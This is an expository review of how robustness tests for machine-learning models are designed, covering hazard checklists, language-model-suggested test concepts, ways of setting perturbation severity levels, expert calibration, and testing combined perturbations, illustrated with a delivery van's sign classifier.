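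Zendel and colleagues tested their checklist entries on stereo vision, in which an algorithm works out depth from two cameras. Six popular algorithms did clearly worse on the parts of the test images that contained hazards from the checklist. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017) extended the test to five datasets and nine algorithms, and again found that images with listed hazards tended to be more difficult. It also used the checklist to identify test cases that none of the five datasets covered.

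These checks support the entries on the list, but they can't reveal a hazard that is missing from it. Zendel and colleagues say that a test dataset will be complete if it includes all the relevant hazards, but this is true only if the checklist is itself complete. The checklist has over 1,000 entries in Zendel's later thesis, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, so the earlier version, which nine experts spent a year on, seems to have been incomplete.

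Guide words also leave much to the experts. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) points out that defining the attributes (the equivalent of parameters) relies on expert knowledge. If nobody lists the state of a sign's surface as a parameter, no guide word will be applied to it, and faded paint may never come up. A blank cell can mean either that a combination is impossible or that nobody in the group could think of an example.

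*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that results may be questionable when there are too many or too few guide words, and that success depends greatly on the analyst's ability and on how the team works together. Teams also have to adapt guide words to new equipment. For example, *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) widened a guide word for data with the wrong value to cover physical output, such as excessive force.

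HAZOP is also limited for machine learning because it assumes that problems arise only when something deviates from the design. The van's classifier misread 50 of 1,000 clean photographs without any such deviation.

Finally, an engineer who uses the published checklist has to decide which entries apply to her task, and she could cross out low sun by mistake. But she would have considered it, and a colleague could see the crossed-out entry and object.

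### Suggestions from a language model

Testers of language models have the same difficulty deciding what to test. Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Testers' Biases* that earlier research dealt mainly with how to write test cases and left the choice of topics to intuition. They mention CheckList, a 2020 testing framework that borrows ideas from software testing. Its creators say that their list of requirements is not exhaustive and that users should add their own.

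Yang and colleagues built Weaver, a tool that expands a tester's list of concepts to test. The tester enters a starting concept, such as "online toxicity", and Weaver asks a language model standard questions about it, based on 25 relations such as "type of", "motivated by" and "located at". It repeats the process to get a second layer of concepts, then recommends ten concepts that are relevant but far apart in meaning. One suggestion for online toxicity is spreading misinformation.

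To test whether Weaver's suggestions help, Yang and colleagues recruited 20 graduate students with varying experience of machine learning. Each student had 30 minutes to test ChatGPT on each of two tasks, deciding what stance a text takes on feminism and deciding what stance it takes on climate change. Students had Weaver's suggestions for only one of the tasks, and the researchers varied the order. In both conditions, a language model helped to write the individual test cases.

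The students identified 57.6 per cent more concepts worth testing with Weaver than without it. To avoid counting near-duplicates as gains, Yang and colleagues also grouped similar concepts into clusters, and the students covered 47.7 per cent more clusters with Weaver. Without it, they increasingly returned to clusters they had already covered and refined the concepts they had. The van's engineer might do something similar if she listed mild blur, severe blur and motion blur but never considered problems outside the camera.

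The longer lists did not lead students to find more failures. They found about 11 failing tests per session with or without Weaver. Yang and colleagues expect that people with Weaver would find more in longer sessions, once those without it ran out of concepts, which is plausible but untested. The suggestions also drew attention away from some topics. Students with Weaver rarely explored science and engineering as a theme in feminism, although those without it often did.

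Two practitioners who were building products with language models also tried Weaver, each in a session of about three hours with a researcher. Both had worked on their models for some time, and both found problems they had not considered. One, who was turning transcripts into instructions, discovered that the model always put the steps in chronological order, even where the speaker had made a detour and the steps needed rearranging.

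The other practitioner, who was working on summaries of computer code, at first got only generic suggestions from Weaver. The suggestions became useful once the starting concept mentioned novice programmers and data visualization. Weaver therefore needed input from someone who knew the deployment environment before it could give useful suggestions.

Yang and colleagues also measured how many human-listed concepts the language model could produce by itself. It covered 90.6 per cent across four tasks. For pedestrian detection, the task closest to the van, it covered 91.8 per cent of 146 concepts that earlier researchers had collected from documents. About a quarter of the links in the team's sample for that task were invalid, so a person still has to sort the output.

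The model missed two kinds of concepts. Some were very specific, such as an old photo, where the model had only "photo". Others combined two ideas that the model had only separately, such as the use of fossil fuels in developing countries. A van braking in fog also combines two ideas, so a language model might miss it, as an engineer might.

Weaver covers topics rather than perturbations, and its student testers were not domain experts. Its results are still more relevant to the van than the hospital figures are, because the students had to decide what to test in a machine-learning model. The results suggest that a language model is useful for adding to a list, but they give less reason to let it write the list alone.

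### Language models in place of the expert

*Domain-Specific Robustness Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, under review) describes DeepBench, which uses a language model to choose perturbations. The user writes a short description of the place where an image model will operate. The language model then picks suitable corruptions from a fixed set, and DeepBench applies them at several severity levels.

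Koddenbrock and colleagues compared eleven language models, including GPT-4o and several that anyone can download, across six domains: medical images, driving, manufacturing, people, satellite images and handheld photography. Each model selected corruptions ten times for each domain, for a total of 660 runs, and a majority vote over the ten runs produced the final set. The researchers checked every set against lists of allowed and forbidden corruptions that were meant to capture expert knowledge. They do not say on their project page who the experts were.

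GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout-17B broke none of the rules, while Mistral-8x7B broke the most. Model size did not reliably predict rule-breaking, since DeepSeek-R1-70B broke more rules than the much smaller Phi-4-14B. The models mostly made sensible choices. They picked changes in brightness, contrast and rotation for every domain, and added clouds for satellite images and rain for driving.

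This is decent evidence that a language model can avoid silly choices, since such a check should catch mistakes like Robust-Benchmark's snow on chest X-rays. It is much weaker evidence that the chosen set matches the conditions in deployment. Suppose the experts allow blur, fog and rain for driving, and the language model picks blur and fog. It would get a perfect score even though both lists omit glare, and it would still do so however many other real conditions both lists omitted.

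Comparing lists from two hospital teams that worked separately could reveal something about what each team missed. A language model is less independent of the experts, because it learned from text that people wrote, probably including much of what the experts have read. It may well miss the same conditions they do, in which case close agreement would make both lists look more complete than they are. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. If the model chooses a condition that the experts ruled out, the model may be wrong, or the experts may have excluded a real condition.

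DeepBench also limits what its language model can add, because the model can't name a condition outside a fixed set, whereas Weaver's could suggest anything. The majority vote then removes any corruption that came up in only one or two of the ten runs, even though such an unusual suggestion might be a forgotten condition. Keeping every suggestion and letting an engineer strike out the bad ones would probably be better for finding omissions.

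Newer language models may choose better than these eleven, but this check could hardly detect the improvement, because three of the eleven already have perfect scores. A harder check would start from pictures that a deployed model got wrong, sort them by cause, and count how many of those causes the language model had picked. Shebl and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the hospital teams, and only 22 incident reports were enough to reveal the omitted doses.

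## How severity levels are set and what they correspond to

Once blur and fog are on her list, the van's engineer has to specify how much of each. Test builders have based these levels on software settings they chose themselves, counts of changes, physical measurements, and experiments on what people can recognise.

### Settings chosen by the author

Each ImageNet-C corruption is a short piece of code with one or more settings, and each severity level fixes their values. YAMLE, a machine-learning library that includes an adapted copy of the code, has these values for two corruptions of full-size photographs:

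| Corruption | Setting | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values from 0 to 1 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| JPEG compression | Quality setting, where lower is worse | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |

Hendrycks and Dietterich use five levels because corruptions occur at varying intensities. That is a good reason to have several levels, but it doesn't explain why noise runs from 0.08 to 0.38. For images 32 pixels wide, the code uses noise from 0.04 to 0.10 instead, so level 5 on a small image is weaker than level 2 on a large one.

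Other researchers have chosen very different severity levels for the same perturbation. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016) tested JPEG quality settings from 20 down to 2, because in early trials the networks' accuracy hardly fell at settings above 20. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026), which is about tracing generated images to their source, uses settings of 90, 75 and 60. Its strongest compression is much milder than the weakest in ImageNet-C. Its strongest noise, about 0.06 on the scale above, is also milder than ImageNet-C's weakest.

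Setting severity levels where accuracy starts to fall makes sense if the aim is to observe how networks fail, but the levels then depend on the model rather than the camera. If the van's camera saves its pictures at JPEG quality 80, the classifier will never receive one at quality 20. The engineer can look up this setting in the camera's software, so she doesn't need a preset five-level scale for JPEG compression.

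Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) analysed over 400 papers for *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* and concluded that benchmarks set perturbation levels arbitrarily, which they think makes the tests less representative and the results less credible. They also object that the code's settings have little to do with how much the image changes. This is slightly overstated, since a higher noise setting does change the image more, but the relation is much looser than severity levels 1 to 5 suggest.

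Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, compared clean photographs with their degraded copies using measures of pixel difference, structural change and perceived similarity, the last of which a neural network learned from human judgements. The severity levels in ImageNet-C were unevenly spaced on these measures, and for some corruptions the measured damage rose only weakly or irregularly from level to level. Level 3 of one corruption can therefore be a much bigger change than level 3 of another.

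Two perturbations with the same name can have different severity scales. Becker and colleagues show this for Gaussian blur, which has one version for robustness tests and another for image-quality research. ImageNet-C uses blur widths of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, while *DistortBench* (2026) lists widths of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 for KADID-10k, a collection of distorted images from image-quality research. Level 3 in KADID-10k therefore has the same width as level 1 in ImageNet-C.

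Measuring the damage makes such scales comparable, but it doesn't tie them to a deployment environment. These measures need a clean copy of each picture. A photograph that the van takes in real fog has no clean copy, so the engineer can't place it on the scale this way. (Other methods estimate quality without a clean original, though Becker and colleagues did not use them.)

Researchers who use ImageNet-C's severity levels often drop some of them. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues used only level 3 to test models that label every pixel of a street scene in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025). They cite Michaelis and colleagues, who had applied the corruptions to street scenes and other photographs, as showing that level 1 is too weak for the task and level 5 too strong. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a vision model's internal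 representations, leaves out level 5 because it often hides the object.

These are reasonable decisions about what makes a useful test, but in these cases nobody checked the levels against road conditions. The choice of levels also changes the score. Suppose the van's classifier has accuracies of 0.93, 0.88, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.40 at five levels of noise. Its average accuracy is 0.73 over all five levels and 0.82 without level 5, while its accuracy at level 3 alone is 0.80. If the camera's noise never exceeds level 1, the relevant accuracy is at least 0.93.

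### Counts and templates

For text, a tester can set severity by counting changes instead of choosing software settings. In TestifAI, level 3 for typos means three typos, which is easy to understand and reproduce. A company can also count the typos in a sample of its customers' messages and set the levels to match, an advantage that Arif and colleagues do not mention.

However, a count is a poor measure of how much damage the changes do. Three typos are a nuisance in a 200-word message but may make "turn off the pump" unintelligible. Their position also matters. A reader can easily repair a typo in "please", but one that turns "now" into "not" reverses an instruction. Basing levels on typos per hundred words would account for length but not position.

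There is no obvious thing to count with tool-calling agents, so in ToolRobustBench Zheng and colleagues assign severity levels by template. They give each kind of change a strength score based on how much information it removes. For example, replacing the tool name "get_weather" with an internal code scores higher than replacing it with another readable name. For three of the four perturbation families, they add up the scores of the changes in a template. For changes to a tool's interface, they combine the score with measurements such as how much of the tool's description survives and how similar the neighbouring tools are.

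Before any model is tested, a program checks that every light template scores above zero, medium above light, and heavy above medium. If a template fails, the program reports an error and produces no test data. A heavy template often adds further changes to the medium one. ImageNet-C's code has no equivalent check, and such a check might well have caught some of the irregular steps that Becker and colleagues measured.

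On average, success fell as severity rose, as intended, from 0.98 on undisturbed tasks to 0.87 at light, 0.72 at medium and 0.49 at heavy. Within some types of perturbation, though, a heavier level was easier. A tool that fails outright with a clear error is scored as a severe fault, but a model can recognise it more easily than a mix of outdated and partial results. Zheng and colleagues therefore describe severity as a controlled amount of stress on the input and do not guarantee that accuracy falls with every step.

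The order of the levels also doesn't show whether a heavy task still has an answer. The hardest type of perturbation removed evidence from what the tool returned. Zheng and colleagues had an annotator judge, for 60 of these tasks, whether the right answer could still be recovered from the damaged result alone. The annotator found at least a partial answer recoverable in all 20 light tasks, 14 of the 20 medium ones and 7 of the 20 heavy ones. The models did worse, and in a larger set of 48 heavy tasks, only one was solved by any of the seven models. The audit may be a little too strict, because the models could also use the original request, but many of the heavy failures are probably due more to the test than to the models.

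The check guarantees only that the severity levels follow the order the builders assigned. It can't show that a "heavy" fault corresponds to a serious problem in a real service, or that real faults get no worse. Someone who runs such a service could compare the templates with a month of its error logs, which would be a much better use of a domain expert than asking whether the label "heavy" seems right.

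### Physical units

Fog shows what a tester gains from physical units. When light travels a distance d through even fog, the share that gets through is

t = exp(−βd)

where β measures how dense the fog is. Meteorologists define visibility, V, as the distance at which 5 per cent of the light remains. Setting exp(−βV) equal to 0.05 gives β = ln(20) / V, or 2.996 / V. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool use this relation in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2018), where they add artificial fog to street photographs.

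The engineer can now work out how much light from a sign reaches the van's camera:

| Distance to the sign | Visibility 1,000 m | Visibility 150 m | Visibility 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 50 m | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 100 m | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.0025 |

At a visibility of 1,000 metres, the usual upper limit for fog, a sign 50 metres away loses only a seventh of its light, and at a visibility of 50 metres it is almost invisible. Distance matters as much as density, since a sign 20 metres away in the thickest of these fogs is nearly as clear as one 50 metres away in the middle fog.

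ImageNet-C doesn't define its fog levels by visibility, but its code allows a rough conversion. The code adds a cloudy random pattern to the picture and then scales the result back down. If the picture contains some pure white, the original keeps 40 per cent of its contrast at level 1 and 25 per cent at level 5. Levels 3 and 4 both keep 29 per cent and differ only in the texture of the cloud. For a sign 50 metres away, this is equivalent to a visibility of about 160 metres at level 1 and 110 metres at level 5, so even level 1 represents dense fog at that distance rather than light mist.

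ImageNet-C fades near and far objects equally, so the visibility that a level corresponds to depends on the object's distance, and no single visibility describes a whole picture at level 1. If the sign is 20 metres away, the same levels correspond to visibilities of 65 and 43 metres.

Once the levels are in metres, the engineer can compare them with records from a weather station. She then only has to decide how thick the fog gets on the van's routes, not what "severe" means. The records can't fully settle this, since the station may be on an airfield while the van drives through a river valley where fog collects. The formula also assumes even fog and leaves out headlights and drops on the lens. But she can see these weaknesses and discuss them with a meteorologist, which would be hard if the severity were given only as "level 3".

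The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), from the software company Kitware, takes a similar approach to cameras. Users can vary the lens's focal length and aperture, the spacing of the sensor's pixels, and the share of incoming light that the sensor turns into an electrical signal. NRTK does the calculations with pyBSM, an open-source model of how light reaches a sensor and becomes an image. A sensor engineer can find many of these values on a data sheet, so these are probably the severity levels that a domain expert can specify best.

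Users of the toolkit must still choose the range themselves. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* recommends realistic operational limits rather than "arbitrary numerical sweeps". In a test of aerial images, for example, the distances should match those in actual use. This is good advice, but users can follow it only if they know the limits or can find them out.

In NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026), last updated in February, Kitware listed the correctness of the algorithms, the reproducibility of the results and the checks on parameter values as verified. It listed operational realism as "In Progress" because it was still collecting real degraded images for comparison. Kitware planned a March comparison with images whose atmospheric and sensor conditions are known. It recommends the toolkit for early screening and for comparing models, but advises against using it for certification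 or to predict field performance precisely.

A simulation can use the correct aperture in millimetres and still produce a different picture from the one the camera would take. Physical units make a severity level checkable, but someone still has to check it. They don't help with perturbations that have no natural unit, such as an ambiguous request to an agent.

### What people can recognise

Another approach is to set severity levels by how bad the images look to people. For KADID-10k, the researchers adjusted 25 distortions by hand until the five levels of each looked roughly evenly spaced, then checked the result with 30 crowdsourced ratings per image. The JPEG settings were 43, 36, 24, 7 and 4. The drop from 24 to 7 is the largest numerically, but it was meant to look about the same size as the others. Even steps are useful for research on image quality, but the van's engineer can't use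 them to decide where her scale should start or stop.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, used people to decide how severe a perturbation should get. Their rule is that a change that doesn't affect a person's decision shouldn't affect the model's. To put different perturbations on one scale, they defined a visual change score. The score is 0 if people can't see the change or if the change improves the picture. Otherwise it is 1 minus a standard measure of how much visual information survives, so a score close to 1 means that little is left.

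They chose the perturbations using the CV-HAZOP checklist. They judged that 45 of 50 image transformations in existing software could produce a hazard on the checklist, and they tested eight, including frost, defocus blur and JPEG compression.

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and the participant then said whether it contained a car. Each perturbation had 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures, and five people judged every picture, for 80,000 answers in all. No participant saw two versions of the same picture. Hu and colleagues then sorted the pairs by visual change score and used a statistical test to find the point at which people became significantly less accurate than on the originals.

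People stayed accurate under heavy distortion, up to a score of 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.91 for Gaussian noise and 0.84 for frost, but only up to 0.48 for random changes of colour. The limits also depended on the pictures. On CIFAR-10's tiny images, the limit fell from 0.84 to 0.61 for frost and from 0.94 to 0.60 for JPEG compression. Hu and colleagues therefore say that the limits can be reused for similar pictures in the same task, but not for a different kind of picture.

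ImageNet-C's levels do not match these limits. Its noise, defocus blur and frost levels stop before people begin to struggle, while its brightness levels continue past that point. *SwordBench* seems to conflict with this, since its level 5 often hid the object, but the tasks differ. Deciding whether a blurry shape is a car is much easier than telling dog breeds apart, which ImageNet also requires, so the same severity level can leave enough detail in an image for one task but not for another.

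Hu and colleagues tested 13 models, and none met their requirements with 95 per cent confidence. Some shortfalls were tiny, such as ResNet-50's score of 0.991 on noisy pictures against a requirement of 0.995. One of the CIFAR-10 models fell much further short, scoring 0.913 on pictures with altered contrast when it needed 0.994. The new ranges also changed the ranking of some models. One ranked first of seven under JPEG compression in CIFAR-10-C, but fifth when judged by its loss of accuracy over the range that people tolerate.

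The conditions in which people can recognise an object still differ from those a model meets in use. A person can read a stop sign through light frost, so this rule requires the van's classifier to do so too, even if the van only drives in Singapore. Hu and colleagues make a similar point about heavy snow in the tropics. They gave every setting of a perturbation the same probability, but acknowledge that the right probabilities depend on the application.

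Deployment conditions can also be more severe than the human limit. Fog on the van's route may sometimes be too thick for any driver to read a sign at 50 metres. A test that stops at the human limit would leave out this fog, but the van will still drive through it, so the engineer needs to know whether the classifier reports low confidence or outputs a speed limit with high confidence. For that test, the correct response is low confidence rather than the name of the sign.

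The choice of people also matters. Almost anyone can recognise a car, but crowd workers could not say how much noise would hide a small tumour in a chest X-ray. A radiologist could, if given more than a fifth of a second to look at the image. Human limits seem most useful for checking whether a test is fair, with the actual range set from measurements of the deployment environment.

### Whether experts give good ranges

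Often there are no measurements, so the engineer has to ask a domain expert. She might ask a fleet manager how much dirt builds up on a camera between cleanings, and request a range with a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value. If the manager is well calibrated, about nine in ten such ranges will contain their true values.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a way to test this, known as the classical model. It combines the judgements of several experts in four steps:

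1. Each expert answers a set of calibration questions, often about ten, from their own field. The organisers know the answers or will soon learn them. For each question the expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value, with a 5 per cent chance that the truth is below the low one and a 5 per cent chance that it is above the high one.
2. The organisers count how many true values fall in each of the four gaps. They then calculate how likely a perfectly calibrated expert would be to do this badly or worse by chance. This is the expert's statistical accuracy.
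3. They also score how informative the ranges are. Narrow ranges score higher.
4. They multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight, and give no weight to anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off. The final answer is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

Suppose two fleet managers each answer ten questions. For the first, two true values fall below his ranges, three fall above them, and five fall inside, including two below his middle value. His statistical accuracy is about 0.014. For the second, one true value falls below her ranges and nine fall inside, including four below her middle value. Her statistical accuracy is about 0.68. Even if his ranges are twice as informative as hers, she gets about 24 times his weight. He may know as much about vans as she does, but he is poor at judging how much he knows.

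Most individual experts in Cooke's collection of panels fail this test at the usual 5 per cent level, typically because their ranges are too narrow, even though the questions were about their own subjects. An engineer who asks one expert for the strongest blur the van will meet should therefore expect the answer to be too low more often than the expert thinks.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, examined 33 expert panels held between 2006 and March 2015. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 32 panels when tested on the same questions used to set the weights. Because that test favours performance weighting, they also set the weights with 80 per cent of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting then did better in 26 panels, on a measure that multiplies statistical accuracy by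 informativeness.

The gain came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted answers were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their statistical accuracy was about three-quarters as high. That may be a bad tradeoff for severity levels, because a range that is too narrow leaves out conditions the van will meet, while one that is too wide adds some unnecessary tests. The engineer might prefer equal weights for the ends of her range and performance weights for her best guess.

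An update by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021), *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting*, covers about 530 experts. Within each panel, they randomly shuffled the answers to every question among the experts, and found that chance could not explain the observed differences in performance. This supports the idea that some experts are better than others at giving ranges, and that a few test questions can help find them.

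Nobody seems to have applied performance weighting to the severity levels of a robustness test. None of the benchmarks or tools above describes asking experts for ranges and scoring their answers. Trying this would not be difficult. The calibration questions could include on how many mornings visibility at the depot fell below 200 metres last winter, or what share of last month's pictures the camera took with a shutter time longer than a fiftieth of a second.

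Where such records exist, the engineer can take her severity levels directly from them. She needs experts for conditions that nobody has recorded, such as dirt on the lens, and an expert who judges fog well may not judge dirt equally well.

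## Combined perturbations and the plausibility of the resulting inputs

Suppose the van's engineer has good severity levels for fog, blur and glare. She still has to decide which of them to apply together, because all three can affect the camera's images on one winter morning.

With six levels each, counting "none", three perturbations give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 settings, and a fourth raises the total to 1,296. An expert who spent a minute on each would need more than 21 hours for the 1,296. Hardly anyone would have an opinion about blur at level 2 with fog at level 4 and glare at level 1 anyway. Most of the settings involve three or four perturbations at once:

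| Perturbations applied | Settings, out of three perturbations | Settings, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 15 | 20 |
| Two | 75 | 150 |
| Three | 125 | 500 |
| Four | – | 625 |
| Total | 216 | 1,296 |

These totals don't account for the order in which the software applies the perturbations. Arif and colleagues calculate that counting every order separately would raise 216 settings to 916. The van's engineer can mostly determine the order by following the light from the scene to the camera. But according to NRTK's documentation, effects applied one after another may still differ from effects that act at the same time.

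### Covering every pair

Software testers have long had the same problem with program settings, and many of them use covering arrays. A covering array is a small set of tests that includes every combination of levels for any t of the factors. When t is 2, the method is called pairwise testing. Four tests are enough for three perturbations that are either present or absent:

| Test | Blur | Fog | Glare |
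|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. With six levels per perturbation, 36 tests cover every pair, while the full grid takes 216. To build the 36 tests, the engineer can number the levels from 0 to 5, take every combination of blur and fog, and set glare to the remainder when blur plus fog is divided by 6.

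A program that picks the combinations seems to help testers. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) describe projects at six companies in which two small teams tested the same application at the same time. One team chose its tests by hand from requirements and use cases, and the other used a pairwise tool. In every project, the team with the tool was significantly more productive in running tests.

The four tests above never apply blur, fog and glare together, so pairwise testing assumes that failures rarely need three or more factors. The main evidence for this assumption comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which studied software failures between 1999 and 2004. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors caused most failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial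 Software Testing* reports that in a web server, a single value triggered roughly 40 per cent of the failures, a pair of values triggered another 30 per cent, and three or fewer factors accounted for almost 90 per cent in total.

NIST considers pairs insufficient and recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors. With only four perturbations, that means running all 1,296 settings. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) warns that a fault may depend on a combination of more factors than the array covers, and says testers typically add random tests for this reason. Kuhn called the data behind the premise "certainly not conclusive" on an early summary page.

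The premise is also less certain for neural networks. A typical bug in ordinary software is a faulty instruction that runs only under certain conditions, such as when altitude is zero and volume is low. An image classifier usually has no such instruction. Each disturbance removes some of the detail the classifier relies on, so four mild disturbances may together remove too much, even if every pair is harmless.

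Some evidence from driving systems supports testing small combinations. NIST quotes a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues in which combinations of three factors were enough to find every type of fault on their list, while random and search-based testing did not always find them all. In *Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2021) used combinations of basic image transformations to test networks that predict a car's steering angle.

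An expert who can't list combinations can still rule some out. If two of four perturbations never occur together, such as heavy snow and heat haze, excluding that pair removes 5 × 5 × 6 × 6 = 900 of the 1,296 settings. This is probably the best use of an expert's time at this step, but wrongly excluding a pair is a serious error because it also removes 900 settings. Some methods instead ask for conditions that are mostly unrelated. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) assumes that domain experts propose "largely independent" conditions. Weather conditions are rarely that independent, since fog, darkness and a wet lens often occur together.

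### Multiplying scores

Conditions can also affect the model independently, whether or not they tend to occur together. Arif and colleagues give an example of three perturbations with separate robustness scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the effects are independent, a tester can multiply the scores instead of running the combined tests. The expected score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for the first pair and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 for all three.

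To find out whether the effects are independent, the tester runs the pairs and compares the results with the products, using a chi-squared test. For each setting σ, let r(σ) be the predicted score, r̂(σ) the measured score and N the number of inputs. The statistic is

χ² = Σ (r̂(σ) − r(σ))² / ( r(σ)(1 − r(σ)) / N )

Each term is the squared gap between measurement and prediction, divided by the average squared gap that chance alone would produce. With 1,000 inputs and a prediction of 0.72, a measured score of 0.70 adds about 2 to the total and a score of 0.65 adds about 24. If the effects are independent, the terms for the 75 paired settings should add up to about 75, and chance would produce a total above 96 only one time in 20. The approximation holds only with enough inputs. By Arif and colleagues' rule, a predicted score of 0.95 needs more than 171.

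Multiplying the scores gives the wrong result if the model makes mistakes on clean inputs. The object detector in their driving task scores 0.822 without any perturbation. Two perturbations that had no effect would each score 0.822, and their product would be 0.676, but the true combined score would still be 0.822. A tester would then infer an interaction between two harmless perturbations. The tester can fix this by dividing each score by the clean accuracy, multiplying the results together, and multiplying once by the clean accuracy. For mild blur and fog in the van, this gives 0.95 × (0.90 / 0.95) × (0.50 / 0.95), or about 0.47, instead of 0.45.

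Arif and colleagues also think that three perturbations are likely to be independent if every pair is. This is often a fair guess, but pairwise independence doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a classifier can recognise a stop sign by its colour, its shape or its lettering, and each of three perturbations hides one of these. Any two perturbations leave one clue, so every pair looks harmless, but all three together hide every clue the classifier can use.

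### Predicting the rest of the grid

Because effects often do interact, TestifAI doesn't rely on multiplication. It works in five steps:

1. The user chooses the perturbations and severity levels.
2. TestifAI runs every setting with at most two perturbations, which is 91 of the 216 settings or 171 of the 1,296.
3. It tests each setting on batches of 100 inputs and stops early once the score settles, meaning that recent batch scores differ by less than 0.005.
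4. It records every answer as right or wrong and uses these records to train a random forest. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, here 100 of them, each of which sorts settings by a series of questions such as "is blur above level 2?" and predicts the accuracy it found in that group. The forest averages the trees.
5. The forest predicts the untested settings, and the user can ask for the score of any region, such as every setting with zoom above level 2.

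The score for a region is an unweighted average over its settings, so a van manufacturer would have to add its own operational profile to turn it into a deployment score.

Arif and colleagues tested the tool on five tasks. In the main experiment, they used three perturbations per task and compared the number of inferences (runs of the model) the tool required with the number required for the full grid.

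| Task | Perturbations | Accuracy on clean inputs | Inferences saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Brightness, zoom, motion blur | 98.4% | 72.7% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Shot noise, brightness, JPEG compression | 94.7% | 61.6% |
| Objects in driving scenes | Shift, enlargement, contrast | 82.2% | 73.15% |
| Traffic signs | Darkening, video transmission errors, blur | 97.6% | 83% |
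| Pairs of questions with the same meaning or not | Synonyms, typos, contractions | 91.2% | 58% |

Skipping the settings with three perturbations saves 58 per cent in every task. Early stopping provides the rest of the savings, though it added none on the question pairs. These savings are useful because the full grid for the question pairs took about 47 hours to run.

The predictions were fairly accurate. Arif and colleagues report an aggregate error below 7 per cent, and for the small photographs and the question pairs, every prediction was within 0.05 of the measured score. They also averaged the scores over 12 regions of the grid. The hardest region had all three perturbations at level 3 or above, so the forest had been trained on none of its 27 settings. The largest error there was 0.109, which is, for example, the difference between a predicted accuracy of 0.50 and a measured one of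 about 0.39.

Some of the figures overstate the tool's accuracy. Over 90 per cent of the errors were within 0.1, but this includes the settings the forest was trained on. If all the larger errors fell on the 125 settings it had not seen, as many as 17 per cent of the predictions for those settings could be off by more than 0.1. Arif and colleagues also chose the forest's design by checking it against some measured results for three perturbations. A user who wants to skip those tests would not have these results.

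Another weakness of a random forest is that it predicts averages of scores it has already seen, so its prediction can't fall below the lowest score among the single perturbations and pairs. If three perturbations together do more damage than any pair, the forest will overestimate the model's robustness where the model is weakest. The errors were also larger and more variable for handwritten digits and traffic signs than for the other tasks, so the predictions may be less reliable for the van. Arif and colleagues suggest running a small number of three-perturbation tests when a user suspects such effects, and show that this improves the predictions.

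Starting with the small combinations still makes sense. When Arif and colleagues trained the forest on the same number of settings picked at random from the whole grid, its errors were consistently larger. With four perturbations, the singles and pairs make up only 13 per cent of the grid, yet the average squared error was already comparable to that with three.

All these errors are differences between predictions and measurements on the same artificial grid, so they can't show whether an image with fog level 4 and blur level 2 looks like anything the van's camera will record.

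### Measuring how natural an input looks

Combining perturbations also makes implausible inputs more likely, meaning inputs that couldn't occur in use or have lost their correct answer. A sign can stay readable under mild fog, mild blur or mild darkening alone but become a dark smear under all three. Inspecting 1,296 sets of pictures by eye would be tedious, so Arif and colleagues use automatic measures to check plausibility.

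For images they use the Kernel Inception Distance (KID). Inception, a network already trained on photographs, turns each picture into a long list of numbers that describes its content. KID compares the lists from the perturbed pictures with those from the clean ones. The distance is close to zero when pictures from the two sets are about as similar to each other as pictures within each set, and it grows as the two sets become less alike. KID describes a whole set of pictures, so it doesn't show whether any particular one is still readable.

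For text, they use BERTScore. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. BERTScore then pairs each word in one sentence with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. A score near 1 suggests that the sentences are close in meaning.

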